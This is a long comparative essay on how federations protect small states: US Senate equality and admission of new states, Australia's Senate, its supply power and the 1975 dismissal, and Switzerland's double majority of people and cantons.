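Congress can admit a new state by ordinary law, without an amendment, although dividing an existing state also requires the consent of its legislature. The Convention declined to require that new states enter as equals, but the National Constitution Center notes that the Supreme Court has since read that requirement into the Constitution and that Congress has included it in nearly every act of admission. Each new state therefore gets two senators. Delaware held 2 of 26 seats when the original thirteen states had all ratified, and it now holds 2 of 100, even though it still has equal suffrage.

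In the invented federation of Alder, Birch and Cedar, the two small units, Birch and Cedar, could block any law by two votes to one. Suppose Alder, which has eight million people, splits into eight units of a million each. All ten units now have equal populations and one vote each. Birch and Cedar keep the votes they had before, but they can no longer block a law, because the people of the former Alder can outvote them eight to two in both houses.

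American politicians have long understood the value of new states. West Virginia broke away from Virginia, which had seceded, and joined the Union in 1863. The Constitution required the consent of Virginia's legislature, and Congress accepted it from a small Unionist body that sat at Wheeling, in the part that wanted to leave. The protection a consent rule gives therefore depends on who may consent for the protected party. Nevada became a state in 1864. According to an anonymous note in the *Harvard Law Review*, quoted in The Universe of Discourse (2020), Republicans in Congress were then worried about Lincoln's reelection and short of votes for the amendment to abolish slavery.

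The largest group came in 1889 and 1890, when Congress split the Dakota Territory in two and admitted North Dakota, South Dakota, Montana, Washington, Idaho and Wyoming. At the 1890 census the six states together had about 1.2 million people and New York had 6 million, yet the six had twelve senators and New York had two. Their first twelve senators were all Republicans. Party advantage was only part of the reason for admitting them, since settlers had been asking for statehood for years and a Democratic House and president agreed to the first four admissions.

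The District of Columbia, which has no senators, is now the main candidate for statehood. The House passed statehood bills in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate voted on neither. In 1978 Congress had instead proposed a constitutional amendment to treat the District "as though it were a state". One critic argued that the amendment needed the approval of all fifty states because it would dilute their votes. Linder thought it valid because its supporters were not trying to weaken small states. The amendment expired in 1985, well short of the 38 ratifications it needed.

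The *Harvard Law Review* note goes much further. According to Dakota Free Press' *Harvard Law Note Proposes 127 New States to Fix Unequal Representation* (2020), the note proposes that Congress shrink the federal district to a few buildings and admit its 127 neighborhoods as separate states. The new states would then help pass four amendments, one of which would move the Senate's powers to a body that represents citizens equally. Ratification would take 133 of the 177 states, so the new states would need only six of the old ones. Congress is very unlikely to try this. If the plan succeeded, Wyoming would still have two senators with the same vote as every other senator, but the Senate would have lost its powers.

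The Senate can also refuse to admit the people a state sends, even though the state keeps its right to seats. Each house of Congress judges the elections and qualifications of its members. GPO notes that the Supreme Court indicated in *Barry v. United States* (1929) that the equal suffrage clause does not stop the Senate from keeping a senator out while it investigates.

Congress had used this power on a much larger scale in December 1865, when it refused to seat anyone from the eleven states that had joined the Confederacy. In June 1866 the Senate approved the Fourteenth Amendment, which mainly protects equal civil rights, by 33 votes to 11. If the 22 missing southern senators had voted no, the amendment would have had exactly half the votes instead of the two thirds it needed. Eight of the 27 ratifications counted toward the amendment abolishing slavery had come from those same eleven states,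 even though they were denied seats in the Senate.

There was a strong case for excluding these states, which had just fought a war against the Union and whose new governments represented only white voters. The clause protects a state's vote regardless of which of its people the state lets vote. There were serious doubts at the time about the ratification of that period's amendments, but Rappaport and Strauss write in *Article V* that nobody now questions that those amendments are part of the Constitution. This is roughly what Suber's view would predict.

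Opponents of votes for Black men, and later for women, tried to extend Article V's equal suffrage clause to cover a state's electorate. They argued that an amendment changing who could vote in a state without the state's consent made it a different state, and so took away the original state's suffrage in the Senate. The courts never accepted this argument. In 1922 the Supreme Court upheld the Nineteenth Amendment against a similar claim that it destroyed Maryland's autonomy.

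### The Australian consent rule

Australia's constitution, in force since 1901, closes some of these gaps. Under section 128, an amendment normally needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in at least four of the six states. If it would reduce a state's "proportionate representation" in either house, a majority of voters in that state must also approve. The phrase refers to a state's share of seats relative to other states, so it protects both an equal share in the Senate and a population-based share in the lower house. The same rule protects a state's minimum number of lower-house seats and its boundaries. Madison had expected American states to ask for protection of their boundaries too.

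Section 128 specifies that the state's own voters give consent, by referendum. It also applies to amendments "in any manner affecting the provisions of the Constitution in relation thereto". The natural reading is that a state's voters must also approve the repeal of their own protection, which would rule out the two-step method.

The Australian parliament can admit a new state by ordinary law and give it fewer senators than each of the original six states has. Parliament can therefore limit how much a new state dilutes the original states' share of seats, but it does not have to. In 1975 the High Court ruled, by four judges to three, that parliament could give two senators each to the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory, which are not states. The consent rule did not apply because this required no constitutional amendment.

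Section 128 probably does not protect the Senate's powers either. On the most natural reading, an amendment that weakened the Senate but left every state's share of the seats alone would need only the usual two majorities. Australia's rule is considerably stronger than the American one, but it still protects only a state's number of seats relative to other states. To protect the influence those seats carry, a small state would also need a veto over changes to the chamber's powers and over the admission of new states. Each such veto would bring a federation closer to the unanimity rule of the Articles of Confederation, which the Americans had to break in order to replace it.

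## Equal states and the power to refuse money in the Australian Senate

Before Australia's six colonies federated in 1901, the smaller ones worried, as Delaware and New Jersey had, that the largest, New South Wales and Victoria, would fill most of the seats in any house based on population. Delegates met in Sydney in 1891 to draft a constitution, and a second convention reworked the draft in Adelaide, Sydney and Melbourne in 1897 and 1898. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Origins of the Senate*, the first convention copied the American Senate and House of Representatives, and the second kept this plan.

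The delegates also wanted to keep *responsible government*, the British system the colonies already used, in which a prime minister and cabinet stay in office only while a majority of the lower house supports them. An American president serves a fixed term, so the two houses of Congress can disagree without bringing down the government. An Australian cabinet would answer to the lower house but need both houses to approve its laws and its money.

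Samuel Griffith, the premier of Queensland and later Australia's first chief justice, raised the difficulty in a March 1891 speech that Parliament of Australia's *Original intent and expectations* quotes at length. He told the convention that nobody had ever tried this combination. He warned that two colonies would probably control the house that made and unmade governments, and that there would be a deadlock at once if the states' house disagreed with it. He still insisted that the states' house have an absolute veto, because he thought the small colonies would not federate without one. Winthrop Hackett of Western Australia predicted that "either responsible government will kill federation" or federation would kill responsible government. Henry Higgins of Victoria, who did not want a strong Senate, agreed that the two were "perfectly irreconcilable".

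Alfred Deakin, also of Victoria, wanted to resolve the conflict by limiting the Senate to revising and delaying bills. Hackett and Richard Baker of South Australia preferred to give up responsible government. Between the conventions, Griffith and Baker worked out two other schemes. In one, the Senate would approve each new ministry at the start of a parliament and could not withdraw its approval. In the other, both houses sitting together would elect a ministry for a fixed term. Either scheme would have given the states' house a role in forming governments. The delegates adopted neither and kept both the Senate and responsible government largely as they were, hoping that politicians would show restraint.

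A few delegates thought the quarrel between large and small states was beside the point. J. M. Macrossan of Queensland said in 1891 that senators would not vote as states, and that "they will vote as members of parties to which they will belong". Deakin said much the same in 1897. He argued that every state already had liberals and conservatives, who would join their counterparts in other states, and that the houses would clash only when different parties controlled them. Most delegates were unconvinced. But if Macrossan and Deakin were right, the veto that the small states were bargaining hard for would end up being used by a party rather than by the small states as a group.

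### Rejecting a budget without amending it

The delegates agreed early on that the Senate could reject any bill, but disagreed about whether it could also amend money bills, which raise taxes or authorize spending. Frederick Holder of South Australia said that a Senate without power over money would be "an absolutely worthless body". Joseph Carruthers of New South Wales had argued the day before that the two and a half million people of his colony and Victoria would supply most of the money, and that it would be intolerable for a minority to control how the federation used it.

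Section 53 of the Constitution sets out the compromise. The Senate cannot introduce bills that tax or spend, and it cannot amend tax bills or the bills that fund the ordinary yearly work of government, but it can refuse to pass them or ask the House to amend them. In return, sections 54 and 55 stop the House from putting unrelated matters into such bills. The ban on amendments restricts the Senate less than it seems to, because a determined Senate majority can keep refusing a bill until the House makes the changes the Senate requested. Edmund Barton, later the first prime minister, defended the distinction between requesting and making amendments, arguing that senators who could only make requests would have to take the blame for any veto themselves.

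Baker compared a Senate with this power to a fort with "only one big gun", which the defenders hardly dare to fire because it may blow up the fort. Griffith thought outright rejection more dangerous than amendment, and also more likely in a federation. He said a Senate that wanted to stop the government could simply "throw out the appropriation bill". Victoria's upper house had already done this, refusing *supply*, the money a government needs to keep running, in 1865, twice in 1867 and in 1877. In 1865 the premier had to warn public servants that he could not pay them.

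Yet most delegates seem to have thought a federal repeat almost unthinkable. William McMillan of New South Wales said it "would mean revolution". The political scientist Brian Galligan attributes their confidence to the politics they knew, in which governments rested on loose factions. Senators from small states might fight over one clause in a budget, but they would have little reason to reject all of it, as two disciplined parties competing for office do. Galligan's explanation depends on guesses about what the delegates imagined, as Parliament of Australia concedes, but it would explain why they fought so long over the power to amend money bills and worried so little about the far greater power to reject them.

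### How the House can override the Senate

Section 7 gives each original state the same number of senators, with a minimum of six. Parliament has raised the number to twelve. Section 24 requires the House to have, as nearly as practicable, twice as many members as the Senate, so a government cannot make the Senate look insignificant by enlarging only the House. The ratio also means that senators are outnumbered about two to one when the houses vote together under section 57.

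The delegates of 1897 spent six days in Sydney debating how to break deadlocks. Some wanted a national referendum on the disputed bill, but the small colonies rejected this because the large ones would have most of the voters. The convention settled on a slower procedure. If the Senate rejects a House bill, fails to pass it or makes amendments the House won't accept, the House must wait three months and pass it again. If the Senate refuses a second time, the governor-general, who represents the monarch, may call a *double dissolution*, which dissolves both houses and puts every seat up for election (normally only half the state senators face the voters at a time). If the new House passes the bill and the new Senate still refuses it, the members of both houses can meet in a *joint sitting* and pass it by an absolute majority of their combined membership.

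In the invented federation of Alder, Birch and Cedar, a joint sitting would have ten members from the lower house and three from the upper, and nine of the thirteen would be Alder's. The two small units could delay a bill until after an election, but Alder could then pass it without their votes.

The convention had wanted to require three fifths of the votes at a joint sitting. But in 1898 the draft constitution won too few votes in New South Wales to take effect there, and in January 1899 the colonial premiers agreed to several changes, including the lower threshold. The Parliament of Australia's *Relations with the House of Representatives* describes section 57 as "a concession of federalism to democracy". A government that uses it puts its own members' seats at risk too. Australia has had seven double dissolutions, in 1914, 1951, 1974, 1975, 1983, 1987 and 2016. The governments that asked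 for the 1914 and 1983 dissolutions lost the elections that followed.

### States, parties and proportional representation

Macrossan's prediction came true quickly. The Labor Party required its members to vote together, and its opponents had merged and adopted similar habits by 1910. In 1905 one observer, H. G. Turner, was already calling the Senate "merely an appendage" of the party that controlled the House. In 1909 senators voted largely on party lines for a constitutional amendment on federal grants that would have moved substantial power from the states to the national government. This was the kind of measure most likely to make senators act together for their states. In 1983 the scholar Hutchison found only about 20 occasions since federation on which senators had demonstrably reacted to a bill as defenders of states' rights rather than as partisans.

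Recorded votes may not show the influence senators use earlier, in private party meetings. In the 1990s, a researcher named Cody interviewed senators from small states, who said that equal representation gave them more weight in those meetings and that they used it mainly to prevent bad outcomes. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and Cody still concluded that small states drew "remarkably limited benefits" from equality. Most of this evidence is decades old, though party discipline has hardly weakened since.

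A better defense of equality concerns how parties win a majority, regardless of how senators vote once elected. In the Parliament of Australia's *Federalism*, a former Clerk of the Senate points out that nobody can form a Senate majority from a minority of the states. New South Wales and Victoria now elect 84 of the 150 members of the House, enough to pass a bill there, but only 24 of the 76 senators. A party that wants a majority in both houses therefore has to win many seats outside those two states. This may affect what parties promise even if senators always vote with their party, and a count of votes like Hutchison's would not show this effect.

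The method of electing senators has probably changed the Senate more than equal representation of the states has. Until the 1940s the leading party in a state usually won all the seats up for election there, and after the 1946 election Labor held 33 of 36. Parliament adopted proportional representation in 1948, and voters first used it in 1949. The usual explanation is that Labor expected to lose the next election and wanted to keep control of the Senate. *The Senate and Proportional Representation* accepts this but adds that reformers had wanted the change since before federation. It also notes that Barton's government included proportional representation in the first electoral bill, but the Senate removed it.

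At an ordinary election each state now fills six seats, and a party needs slightly more than one seventh of the state's vote to be sure of winning a seat. The large parties often win similar numbers of seats, and small parties hold the balance of power. Between 1910 and 1949 governments lacked a Senate majority for only two brief periods. Since 1981 only John Howard's government has had a majority, from 2005 to 2007. If seats were allocated in proportion to state population and filled by the same method, governments would probably find the Senate almost as hard to control.

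Proportional representation has also produced some senators who openly bargain for their states, because they have no large party to answer to. Jacqui Lambie, who leads a small party in Tasmania, supported the government's tax cuts in 2019, and the government then canceled Tasmania's public housing debt of about $157 million. Few senators can bargain this way, and only when the large parties are divided evenly enough to need their votes.

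### The joint sitting of 1974

Labor won the House in 1972 under Gough Whitlam, after 23 years in opposition, but never had a majority in the Senate. The opposition Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and Country parties, did not accept that he had a mandate, and in April 1974 it threatened to block supply. Whitlam chose to hold an election for both houses, on the grounds that the Senate had already refused six bills twice. According to ABC News (2024), Labor won 66 seats in the House to the Coalition's 61, while each side had 29 senators and two other senators belonged to neither.

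The Senate refused the six bills a third time, and on August 6 and 7 all 187 members of the two houses met in the only joint sitting Australia has ever held. Passing a bill took 94 votes. Labor had 66 House members and 29 senators, 95 in all, so it could pass all six bills without help. Under the original three-fifths rule, which the premiers changed in their bargain of 1899, each bill would have needed 113 votes and all six would have failed.

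Parliament of Australia's *Joint sitting* lists the six laws that passed. Two set up public health insurance, three dealt with elections and representation, and one created a national authority for petroleum and minerals. The High Court later struck down the petroleum law because the House had counted the required three-month delay from its own first vote on the bill rather than from the Senate's refusal. A court that enforces each step of the procedure gives the Senate some protection, because the government cannot skip the delay.

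One of the election laws gave the territories seats in the Senate, and the High Court upheld it in 1975. Senators had rejected the law three times, so the joint sitting changed the Senate's membership against its will. The territories still have only two senators each because section 7 guarantees equality only to the original states. AAP's *Not healthy for democracy* reports that Tasmania has about 576,000 people and twelve senators, while the Australian Capital Territory has 486,000 people and two.

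A parliamentary committee recommended four senators for each territory in 2023, according to The Tally Room's *The last election before we expand the parliament?* In 2025 Don Farrell, the minister responsible for elections, asked the same committee to consider the size of Parliament as a whole. Two more senators for each state would add twelve in total, and section 24 would then require about 24 more members of the House. Voters rejected a proposal to remove this link between the sizes of the two houses in a 1967 referendum, with only New South Wales in favor. The opposition put the cost of 24 more members and 14 more senators at $620 million over eight years. On April 2, 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ruled out enlarging Parliament, saying that the campaign against it would be bad for democracy. The committee's interim report left the question for a final report due in November, according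 to The Southern Wire's *An assault on democracy according to inquiry* (2026).

### The crisis of 1975

The Constitution originally let a state's parliament fill any Senate seat that fell vacant between elections, which made sense if senators represented states. Since proportional representation began, state parliaments had by custom chosen someone from the former senator's party, so that a death or resignation would not change an election result.

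Two states broke the custom in 1975. In February Lionel Murphy, a Labor senator from New South Wales, left to join the High Court. The state's parliament, under a Liberal premier, replaced him with Cleaver Bunton, an independent mayor. In June Bertie Milliner, a Labor senator from Queensland, died, and that state's parliament chose Albert Field, a Labor member who openly opposed Whitlam. A legal challenge kept Field out of the chamber in October, when the crisis began.

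By then one of the two unattached senators had joined the Liberals, which gave the Coalition 30 votes to Labor's 27. Bunton and the other unattached senator, Steele Hall, also opposed blocking the budget, bringing Labor's side to 29. A Labor senator in Milliner's seat would have produced a tie, and because a tied motion fails in the Australian Senate, the Coalition could not have postponed the budget. It could still have defeated the budget bills, which would also have failed on a tie, but some Coalition senators were uneasy about voting them down outright.

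On October 15 the leader of the opposition, Malcolm Fraser, announced that the Coalition would hold up the budget. A senior minister had just resigned for misleading Parliament about attempts to borrow money overseas. The next day the Senate voted not to proceed with the main spending bills until Whitlam agreed to an election for the House. He refused, and the House kept affirming its confidence in him. The government expected to run short of money around the end of November.

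On November 11 Whitlam went to the governor-general, John Kerr, to ask for an election for half the Senate. Kerr dismissed him and appointed Fraser as caretaker prime minister, on condition that Fraser get the budget passed and call a general election. That afternoon the Senate passed the spending bills with the support of Labor senators, who had not yet heard that Whitlam was out of office. The House then voted no confidence in Fraser, 64 to 54, and asked Kerr to reappoint Whitlam. Kerr dissolved both houses before he would see the Speaker, relying on section 57 and more than twenty of Whitlam's bills that the Coalition had blocked. On December 13 the Coalition won 91 of the 127 House seats and a majority in the Senate, and the blocked bills lapsed.

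### The power to stop a government

Kerr acted on the view that a prime minister who cannot get supply from Parliament must call an election or resign. The chief justice, Garfield Barwick, had privately advised him that he was entitled to act on it. Because both houses must pass supply, this view makes a government depend on the Senate as well as the House. Some of the founders had reasoned the same way. In 1901 John Quick and Robert Garran, who wrote the standard early commentary on the Constitution, set out the argument that a states' house could show its lack of confidence in a ministry by refusing it money.

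Whitlam and his supporters held that only the House makes and unmakes governments. Precedent also supported them, because the Senate had never before refused supply to a government, and many people thought this restraint had become a convention. Labor's own record weakened its appeal to that convention, since in 1970 Whitlam, then in opposition, had promised to vote against a budget in both houses to bring down the government.

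Galligan attributes the constitutional problem to a gap in section 57, not to the Senate's power over money bills. A government that loses a vote on supply needs an answer within weeks, but section 57 lets the houses vote together only after the Senate has refused a bill, refused it again after a three-month wait, and refused it a third time after an election.

The Coalition had the better case on whether the Senate had the power to refuse money. Section 53 grants that power, and Griffith had told the delegates plainly what it could mean. The small states had won this veto to protect themselves from the large ones, but that purpose is much harder to see in what happened. A national party used the veto to force an early election. Every state had returned four or five Labor senators out of ten at the 1974 election, so the states had no common position for the Senate to defend. New South Wales,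 the largest state, had helped to weaken Labor's numbers.

The size of Fraser's victory also does not settle whether blocking supply was legitimate. Fusaro argued in 1966 that the Senate's obstruction counts as proper review if voters later reward the party behind it. Parliament of Australia objects that senators cannot apply this test when they have to decide. The test also rewards a party for choosing an unpopular government to obstruct, whether or not the obstruction protected any state.

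In a 1977 referendum, voters closed one gap by amending section 15, with majorities in all six states, so that a replacement senator must come from the same party as the person replaced. The amendment put political parties into the Constitution for the first time, in the clause that had treated senators as delegates of their states. The Senate can still refuse supply, the governor-general can still dismiss a prime minister, and the section 57 procedure is no faster than before.

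When the Senate rejects a new law, the old one stays in force and the government carries on, but there is usually no such fallback when it rejects the annual budget. Last year's authority to spend runs out and public servants go unpaid. The power to refuse money is therefore much more than defensive. It let a Senate majority threaten the existence of the government, though the Senate could not appoint a prime minister or pass a budget of its own. Someone outside both houses had to decide who would govern in the meantime. Kerr made that decision, and the House voted no confidence in his choice the same afternoon.

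The founders could have adopted a remedy proposed by Richard O'Connor of New South Wales, which would have sent a deadlock over supply straight to a joint sitting, with no election first. The vote at such a sitting in October 1975 would have been extremely close. Labor had lost a seat since 1974 and had 65 members in the House and 27 in the Senate. With Bunton and Hall it would have had 94 votes, exactly an absolute majority of the 187 members of both houses. Another remedy is to let last year's budget continue automatically until the houses agree on a new one. Either rule would leave small states their veto over ordinary laws but remove most of the Senate's power to threaten a government. Small states would then lose much of the bargaining power that Holder thought an equal vote needed to be worth anything.

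## The Swiss rule that needs both people and cantons

An amendment to the Swiss constitution needs a double majority, one of the people voting and one of the cantons. This gives the cantons a second veto besides their seats in an upper chamber. It applies mainly to the constitution, and voters use it directly. Australia's small states, by contrast, won a veto over every law and budget, and political parties ended up using it.

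Article 140 of droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* (1999) requires this double majority for three kinds of decision: constitutional amendments, joining an organization for collective security or a supranational community, and emergency laws that have no basis in the constitution and stay in force for more than a year. Ordinary laws and many treaties go to a referendum only if 50,000 voters or eight cantons ask for one within 100 days, and then a majority of the voters is enough. Cantons have forced such a vote once, over a package of tax cuts that voters rejected in 2004.

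A canton's voters, not its government, decide its vote. Each person casts one ballot, which counts toward both the national total and the canton's result. Twenty of the 26 cantons have a full vote. Under article 142 of the constitution, as published on droit-bilingue.ch, the other six have half a vote each: Obwalden, Nidwalden, Basel-Stadt, Basel-Landschaft, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden. The total is 23 votes, so an amendment needs at least 12, and a tie at 11.5 each defeats it.

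The half votes come from three old divisions. Unterwalden split into Obwalden and Nidwalden in the Middle Ages, Appenzell split over religion in 1597, and Basel split in 1833 after an armed conflict between the city and the countryside. In each case the two halves kept sharing one vote. If Congress had treated the Dakotas this way in 1889, each would have received one senator. The Swiss do not apply the principle consistently, since Jura received a full vote when it broke away from Bern in 1979. Half votes do not reflect population either. Basel-Landschaft has about 300,000 people and half a vote, while Uri has fewer than 40,000 and a full vote.

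### The settlement of 1848

Before 1848 Switzerland was a league of cantons, which had one vote each in an assembly called the Diet. In 1845 seven Catholic and mostly conservative cantons formed a defensive alliance, the Sonderbund. The liberal majority in the Diet ordered them to dissolve it and in November 1847 defeated them in a war that lasted less than four weeks and killed roughly a hundred people. The winners then wrote a federal constitution that created a two-chamber parliament on the American model and required a majority of voters and a majority of cantons for every later revision.

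Swissinfo describes the cantonal majority as a balancing mechanism for the losers of the Sonderbund War of 1847. The defeated cantons had far less bargaining power than Delaware or New Jersey in 1787, because they had just fought and lost. The Swiss case is therefore better evidence than the American one that a majority may protect a minority out of prudence. It is not evidence of pure generosity, because the Diet voted by cantons and several small cantons on the winning side had their own reasons to keep an equal vote.

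Fifteen and a half cantons approved the constitution and six and a half rejected it. Of the seven defeated Sonderbund cantons, only Lucerne and Fribourg counted as approving. Lucerne counted abstentions as yes votes, and Fribourg's new liberal parliament decided without a popular vote. The Diet then declared the constitution in force for all cantons, although conservatives held that the 1815 treaty that bound the old league together could be changed only by unanimous consent. The Americans had replaced the Articles of Confederation in much the same way.

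The protection was also weaker than it looks. At the 1850 census the seven cantons had about 17 percent of the population and 7 of the 22 cantonal votes. Blocking an amendment took 11 votes, so they needed allies. In the first hundred years the cantons overruled a popular majority only once, in 1866, on a federal power over weights and measures. Catholic conservatives probably gained more from the optional referendum on ordinary laws, which was introduced in 1874 and requires only a popular majority. They used it to defeat a series of liberal laws, often with the help of French-speaking Protestants who disliked centralization, and in 1891 the liberals gave them a seat in the government.

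### Ten proposals that won the people and lost the cantons

Between 1848 and the end of 2025, more than 400 Swiss proposals needed a majority of both voters and cantons. Ten of them won a majority of voters but failed because too few cantons approved them.

| Date | Proposal | Voters in favor | Cantons for | Cantons against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 14, 1866 | Federal power over weights and measures | 50.4% | 9½ | 12½ |
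| March 13, 1955 | Protection of tenants and consumers through price controls (popular initiative) | 50.2% | 7 | 15 |
| November 15, 1970 | Federal finances and taxes | 55.4% | 9 | 13 |
| March 4, 1973 | Education | 52.8% | 10½ | 11½ |
| March 2, 1975 | Federal power to steady the economy | 52.8% | 11 | 11 |
| February 27, 1983 | Energy policy | 50.9% | 11 | 12 |
| June 12, 1994 | Support for culture | 51.0% | 11 | 12 |
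| June 12, 1994 | Easier naturalization for young foreigners | 52.8% | 10 | 13 |
| March 3, 2013 | Family policy | 54.3% | 10 | 13 |
| November 29, 2020 | Responsible business (popular initiative) | 50.7% | 8½ | 14½ |

Most of these defeats turned out to be delays. A revised version of the 1970 tax proposal passed seven months later with every canton in favor. The federation gained a power to steady the economy in 1978 and an energy article in 1990, and in 2006 the people and all the cantons accepted new articles on education. Supporters of easier naturalization waited until 2017 and won a narrower measure, limited to the grandchildren of immigrants. The veto has thus usually led the federal majority to return with a proposal that more cantons could accept, after waits ranging from months to decades.

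The family article of 2013 would have required the federation and the cantons to help parents combine work with raising children. Cantons would have had to provide enough childcare, and the federation could have set standards if they fell short. The government and both chambers of Parliament recommended it. The right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP) led the opposition, arguing that the state would intrude on families and that the cost to taxpayers would be heavy. The French-speaking west, Ticino and Zurich voted yes. The rural German-speaking cantons of the center and east mostly voted no, and the article fell two cantonal votes short of the 12 it needed. The rule worked roughly as its defenders say it should, since the article would have given the cantons a new duty and the federation a new power over them, and most cantons rejected it. The federation continued to subsidize new nursery places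 under an ordinary law, as it had since 2003.

The defeat of the responsible business initiative in 2020 is harder to defend on those grounds. A coalition of charities and campaign groups wanted companies based in Switzerland to respect human rights and environmental standards abroad. People harmed by a Swiss company's foreign subsidiary could have sued the parent company in Swiss courts, and it would have been liable unless it proved it had taken due care. The government, most of Parliament and the main business associations opposed the initiative. It won the national vote by fewer than 40,000 ballots but carried only Zurich, Bern, Basel-Stadt, Ticino and five western cantons, which together counted for eight and a half cantonal votes. A milder law took effect in 2022. It introduced duties to report and to check supply chains for child labor and minerals from conflict zones, but no new liability.

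Corporate liability was already a federal matter, so the initiative took almost nothing from the cantons. It needed their approval because it would have amended the constitution, which is all that Swiss citizens can use a federal popular initiative to do. Parliament could have passed the same liability rule as an ordinary law, which does not need the cantons' approval. The cantonal count is therefore a greater obstacle to citizens who want a new rule than to a parliament that wants the same one.

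Other proposals have won a majority of cantons but only a minority of voters. This happened to proportional representation for the lower house in 1910 (it passed eight years later), a civil defense article in 1957, and an SVP initiative against abuse of asylum in 2002, which lost by about 4,200 votes. In 2016 an initiative to end tax disadvantages for married couples won sixteen and a half cantons and 49.2 percent of the vote. The Federal Supreme Court annulled that vote three years later because the government had badly understated how many couples were affected. Swissinfo's *Majority of the cantons* points out that a majority of cantons is never enough by itself. The cantons can therefore only block an amendment, like the two small units in the invented federation of Alder, Birch and Cedar.

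### The smallest minority that could block

In that federation, about 10 percent of the people could also veto an amendment. Suppose all ten million inhabitants vote. If everyone in Alder votes yes, and slightly more than half of the voters in each of Birch and Cedar vote no, the amendment loses by two units to one, although about nine million people voted for it.

The Swiss figure is close to this. Switzerland had about 5.5 million eligible voters at the end of 2020. Blocking an amendment takes eleven and a half cantonal votes. The combination with the fewest voters is the nine smallest full cantons (Glarus, Uri, Schaffhausen, Jura, Zug, Schwyz, Neuchâtel, Graubünden and Thurgau) plus every half-vote canton except Basel-Landschaft. Together these cantons have about 990,000 voters. If turnout were equal everywhere, slightly more than half of those voters, or 9 percent of the national electorate,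 could stop an amendment that everyone else wanted.

Nothing like this has happened. The largest popular majority that the cantons ever overruled was in 1970, when 44.6 percent of voters opposed the proposal. Every proposal with a larger majority has passed. The theoretical minority would have to be spread across the cantons without wasting a vote, and it would need the support of cantons that seldom agree. Neuchâtel, Jura and Basel-Stadt all voted for the responsible business initiative, for example, while Uri, Schwyz and Glarus voted against it. In practice the rule works more like a slightly higher threshold for the popular vote. A proposal with 51 percent is at risk of failing, while one with 55 percent will probably pass.

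The raised threshold helps small cantons much more than it helps French and Italian speakers. Swissinfo reports that a vote in Appenzell counts 40 times as much as one in Zurich. This is right for Appenzell Innerrhoden, where about 12,000 voters share half a cantonal vote, while some 950,000 share Zurich's single vote. The political scientist Adrian Vatter told Swiss public radio and television that the cantonal majority protects "the small, more conservative cantons". The six cantons with French-speaking majorities and Italian-speaking Ticino have seven votes between them, far too few for a veto, and they were on the losing side in 2013. Madison's complaint that an equal vote may protect the wrong minority applies here, since language probably divides the Swiss more today than the religious quarrel of 1847 does.

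### Proposals for reform

Some reformers would give populous cantons more votes. Others would keep one vote per canton but make it harder for the cantons to overrule the people, for example by letting them block a proposal only if two thirds of them vote against it. Past results suggest these ideas would have very different effects.

Giving the six half-vote cantons full votes would have left the responsible business initiative with only 9 of 26 votes. Doubling the votes of the seven cantons with more than 400,000 people would still have left it short, at 12½ to 17½, because Zurich, Bern, Vaud and Geneva would have added four votes in favor and Aargau, St. Gallen and Lucerne three against. If blocking a proposal had required opposition from two thirds of the cantons, nine of the ten blocked proposals would have passed, all but the price controls of 1955. Letting a popular majority of at least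 55 percent prevail on its own would have changed the result only for the tax proposal of 1970.

Supporters of reform argue that the conflict behind the rule has faded while its effect has grown. Eight of the ten defeats date from 1970 or later. Defenders answer that most amendments move power from the cantons to the federation, and that the cantons should have to agree to give it up. That is true of most amendments in the table, and a two-thirds requirement would make the cantons' agreement close to a formality. The defenders' argument is weaker when an amendment leaves cantonal powers alone, as in 2020. A narrower reform could require a majority of cantons only for amendments that affect their powers, but someone would have to decide which amendments do.

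No reform of the cantonal majority has reached a referendum. The rule is part of the constitution, so changing it requires a majority of the cantons. If each canton's weight were strictly proportional to its population, cantons that now hold about 8 of the 23 votes would gain influence and the rest would lose it. Reform would therefore need at least four more votes from the cantons that would lose. The proposal would also first have to pass the Council of States, the upper chamber, where the small cantons have equal seats. Basel-Landschaft has long sought a full vote, which would reduce the other cantons' influence very little, but it has not obtained one.

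The Swiss rule thus applies to its own repeal, whereas Article V of the American constitution does not expressly protect its guarantee of equal suffrage from repeal. But the Swiss rule is weaker in that it protects the cantons only as a group, while Sherman's proviso of 1787 protects each state separately. At least on the text of articles 140 and 142, a majority of the people and 12 cantonal votes could reduce Uri to half a vote against its will.

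### The dispute over the European treaties

Since 2025 Swiss politicians have been arguing about whether a package of treaties with the European Union needs the cantons' approval. The package, known as Bilaterals III, covers areas including free movement of people, state aid, transport, electricity, food safety and research. It does not formally amend the constitution or make Switzerland a member of the EU. In April 2025 the Federal Council, the seven-member government, concluded that the package should be subject to an optional referendum with a simple popular majority. *Swiss government favours simple majority vote on EU deal* (Le News, 2025) reports that foreign minister Ignazio Cassis admitted the choice was partly tactical, since the deal might not survive a double majority.

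Past votes give the government reason to worry. In 1992 voters rejected joining the European Economic Area, the EU's extended single market, by fewer than 24,000 votes, but 16 of the 23 cantonal votes went against it. In 2002 membership of the United Nations won 54.6 percent of the popular vote and exactly the 12 cantonal votes it needed. The new treaties would probably need a popular majority of about 55 percent to be safe.

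The SVP, which opposes the treaties, wants the cantons to vote. In its reply to the government's consultation, the SVP (2025) argues that the package, whatever its form, changes the substance of at least two articles of the constitution, one on limiting immigration and one on competition. The argument has some force, because a rule about amendments would protect little if a treaty could have the same effect without an amendment. But Parliament can adopt treaties and laws on subjects the constitution covers without changing it, and the government maintains that these treaties are compatible with its current text. In a November 2025 Demoscope poll reported in Swissinfo's *Survey*, 51 percent sided with the government in thinking a popular majority was enough, while 39 percent wanted a majority of the cantons as well.

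A committee of the Council of States proposed a way to require a majority of the cantons without settling whether the treaties already needed one. In May 2026, it proposed adding a transitional provision on the package to the constitution, according to Bluewin's *Council of States committee wants a majority of the cantons* (2026). This would be a constitutional amendment, which needs a majority of both the people and the cantons. The committee had split six to six on the question, and its president broke the tie, Swissinfo reports. Article 141a in Legislationline's *Constitution of the Swiss Confederation* (1999) already lets Parliament attach amendments to a treaty that must go to a mandatory referendum. The committee's proposal instead uses an amendment to make the referendum mandatory.

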